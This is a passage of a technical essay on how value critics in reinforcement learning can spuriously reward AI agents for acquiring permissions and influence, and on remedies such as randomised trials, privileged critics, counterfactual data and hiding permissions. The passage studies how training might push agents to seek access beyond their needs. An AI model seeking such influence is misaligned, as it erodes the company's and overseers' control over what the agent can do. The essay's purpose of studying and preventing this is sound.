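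Nobody appears to have run this test on a critic's response to influence, but *RATE* (2024) describes a close precedent for reward models. It estimates how much an attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment, affects a reward model's score by having a language model rewrite the answer with that attribute changed. Because the rewrite also alters other things, such as grammar and tone, a second rewrite changes the attribute back. If rewriting had no side effects, the second rewrite would restore the original score, so any remaining difference helps to correct for those side effects.

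Permissions may occupy a single field that the company can edit exactly, but other signs of influence are spread through the text, such as a customer's tone or the output of a tool that only trusted agents can use. Editing only the field makes the state inconsistent. For example, a record might show that an agent with read-only access deployed a fix to production ten minutes earlier. No such state appeared in the critic's training data, so the critic must extrapolate, and two critics that fit the logs equally well could make very different predictions.

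Even a consistent edit can produce a combination that is rare in the data. If customers judged competence perfectly, no competent version would have narrow permissions, so no data would constrain the critic's predictions for that combination. The company can reduce the problem by editing the customer's reply to a request for access, using the wording of real approvals and refusals. It can also train several critics from different starting points and distrust the test where they disagree.

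A randomised trial avoids editing altogether. Just after assignment, the two groups differ on average only in their permissions, so the difference between the critic's average predictions for them is the gain it predicts from the permissions, measured on real states. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is the true effect. The same jobs therefore provide both numbers, as long as the company doesn't train the critic on them before the comparison.

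### Telling the critic who is acting and how hard the job is

If the trial shows that part of the predicted gain is spurious, the most obvious remedy is to give the critic the missing information. In the worked example, a critic given the version behind each job predicts no gain. However, it has to learn about each version from that version's own jobs, and a newly released version has none. A list of past results, like the one Zhang and colleagues gave their value model, applies to new versions more easily than a name does. But their model predicts success only from the initial prompt, so it would not help with predictions midway through a job.

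One loss from their training method may be more useful here than the model itself. It compares only jobs done by the same checkpoint, and they prove that adding any constant to all of that checkpoint's scores leaves the loss's gradient unchanged. A loss like this would remove confounding between versions, because comparing a version's wide-permission jobs with its narrow-permission ones cancels out its overall competence. It would not remove confounding from clients whom the agent suits unusually well, and a separate loss would have to keep the predictions on the scale of real success rates.

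Ratings of task difficulty address a different source of bias. Someone must rate each task before the agent starts, since a rating based on how the task went would partly reveal the outcome.

*Le Critique*, from Mistral AI, tests the general idea of a privileged critic, which sees information that the policy doesn't. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on reasoning puzzles, code prediction and Sudoku. The critic saw the correct answer, except in code prediction, where it saw three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. Privileged critics produced the highest final reward in all four comparisons, with two or three runs of each method. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. On code prediction, using an ordinary critic as the baseline worked slightly worse than using the group average,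 and the privileged critic did better than both.

The extra information is safe for the policy update if it is independent of the current action given the state:

z ⊥ a_t | s_t

Here z is the extra input, a_t is the action and s_t is all the input available to the policy at that point. If z depends on the chosen action, the baseline does too and no longer cancels from the average update. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows a reference answer written in advance, and rules out later actions, the job's reward and any later feedback on the job.

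A difficulty rating made before the job meets the condition. The version's identity also meets it when the update uses only that version's jobs, because the identity is then constant. Advance knowledge that the customer will grant access at the end of this turn fails it, because the grant may depend on whether the agent asks. A confounded critic with that knowledge would predict 0.78 instead of 0.42 before a successful request, and training would subtract the larger number from the reward. At λ = 1, this would wrongly penalise successful requests by 0.36.

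The condition protects only the baseline, so with λ below 1 an error attached to permissions can still reward influence. Setting λ closer to 1 reduces this problem but makes updates noisier. In *Le Critique*, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 significantly improved the reward with both ordinary and privileged critics. At that setting, the first token of an 8,192-token response keeps about 40% of the weight on the final outcome. For influence that lasted through the whole response, 0.22 of the spurious 0.36 would remain. A developer who tunes λ for performance alone might therefore leave most of the error in place. Privileged information eases this conflict somewhat, because a critic that predicts outcomes better leaves less noise for a lower λ to remove.

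The researchers also suggest pretraining critics on data from many different policies, so that they adapt better as the policy changes. For agents that acquire influence, this would recreate the pooled log that caused the confounding, unless the critic's input also identified the policy that produced each job. The researchers' experiments used small models and responses of at most 32,000 tokens, in tasks where an agent could gain no lasting influence. A value model also needs its own computing hardware.

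### Changing what the critic learns from

Another approach is to add training examples that break the association. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models with a method called Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie, because neither answer helps with the question. These ties teach the reward model to ignore differences in style without anyone having to list those differences.

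With one 9-billion-parameter model, Crome raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 81.2% to 87.8%. It also did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 tests that altered the input without changing its meaning. On the hardest chat questions, though, some versions scored about 3 points lower than an earlier method for robust training.

The equivalent for a critic would be pairs of states that differ only in permissions. The label for each pair should come from the randomised trial. If the trial found an effect of 0.05, the critic should learn to value the state with wide permissions 0.05 higher. Labelling the pairs as ties would force the predicted gain to zero, which assumes that permissions have no effect before the company has settled whether they do. The company would need a separate estimate for each kind of permission and perhaps for each kind of job, and the edited states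 could be as unrealistic as those in the editing test.

Crome's other examples would transfer less well. The method's mathematical analysis assumes that spurious attributes are not consequences of causal ones, but influence is a consequence of competence. A realistic rewrite that made the agent more competent would also give it wider permissions, so comparing the original with the rewrite couldn't separate competence from influence.

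Yang and colleagues instead divide a reward model's internal representation into two parts and predict the reward from only the first. A second predictor estimates the reward from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever information makes the estimate accurate. To test this, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, which happen to be the same proportions as in the worked example. They then added the phrase to some answers at random in test data similar to the training data. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, while theirs lost 1.7.

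The method would probably fail when competence is hidden from the critic. In the paper's test, the answers themselves contained the evidence of quality, so the model could predict quality without relying on the phrase. A critic that can't observe competence has no such substitute, and influence really does help it predict reward. The second predictor would detect any influence left in its part, and training would push that information into the part that determines the prediction. The method learns its division from labels, without interventions, so it can't distinguish useful influence from influence that merely accompanies success.

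Active sampling changes how often the critic sees each example. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained several value functions together and sampled examples more often when the functions disagreed on them. In a small driving game, a tile flashed yellow whenever the vehicle in front had stopped, and obeying the tile instead of the traffic light was the right choice in 98% of the data. With ordinary sampling, an agent that could see the tile took four times as many training steps to learn the task as one that couldn't. Active sampling removed most of this delay. In the car-racing game Enduro, it raised the final reward by about 40%, and it still beat ordinary sampling with only 70% of the data.

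These gains required training several value functions and repeatedly rescoring the data. They also depended on the data containing a few cases that broke the correlation, and on the true cause being visible, as the traffic light was. In the company's logs, the informative cases are runs by competent agents with narrow permissions and by weak agents with wide ones. A critic whose inputs don't reveal competence can't identify these cases, or distinguish a weak agent's failure with wide permissions from bad luck.

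Gupta and colleagues also tried sampling by the size of the prediction error. In the worked example, sampling jobs in proportion to the error, without correcting for the uneven sampling, would move the critic's predictions from 0.78 and 0.42 to about 0.65 and 0.46, reducing the predicted gain from 0.36 to 0.19. But the gain would fall by the same amount if influence had caused all of the original difference, so this sampling can't separate the spurious part from the real part.

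### Hiding influence from the critic

The company could delete permissions from the critic's input. In the worked example, every run would then get a prediction of 0.60, and the spurious gain would disappear. In practice, the critic might still infer permissions from the tools an agent uses or the commands it runs. The company would have to remove those clues too, which would also remove much of the information the critic needs to judge the work.

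Deleting permissions from the critic's input also hides any real effect. Suppose wide permissions raise every run's chance of success by 0.10 and last for the 50 steps until the run ends. Without permissions in its input, the critic doesn't raise its value estimate when the customer grants access. The action that won the access then gets credit only from the final outcome, which has just 8% of its full weight at λ = 0.95. Training would therefore give too little credit to an agent that sensibly asks for access it needs. At λ = 1 the action would still receive the full 0.10 on average, because the observed rewards include the benefit regardless of the critic's input.

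Suppose asking for production access takes time and lowers the agent's chance of finishing the current job by 0.04, but getting access raises that chance by 0.10. Even a perfectly accurate critic would credit the 0.10, so training would reinforce a request that succeeds, and no correction for confounding would change that. If the company doesn't want its agent to seek access even when access helps, it has to change the reward or take the decision about access away from the agent. For instance, it could subtract from the reward for each permission the agent acquires, or have staff set permissions before a job begins and ignore requests made during it.
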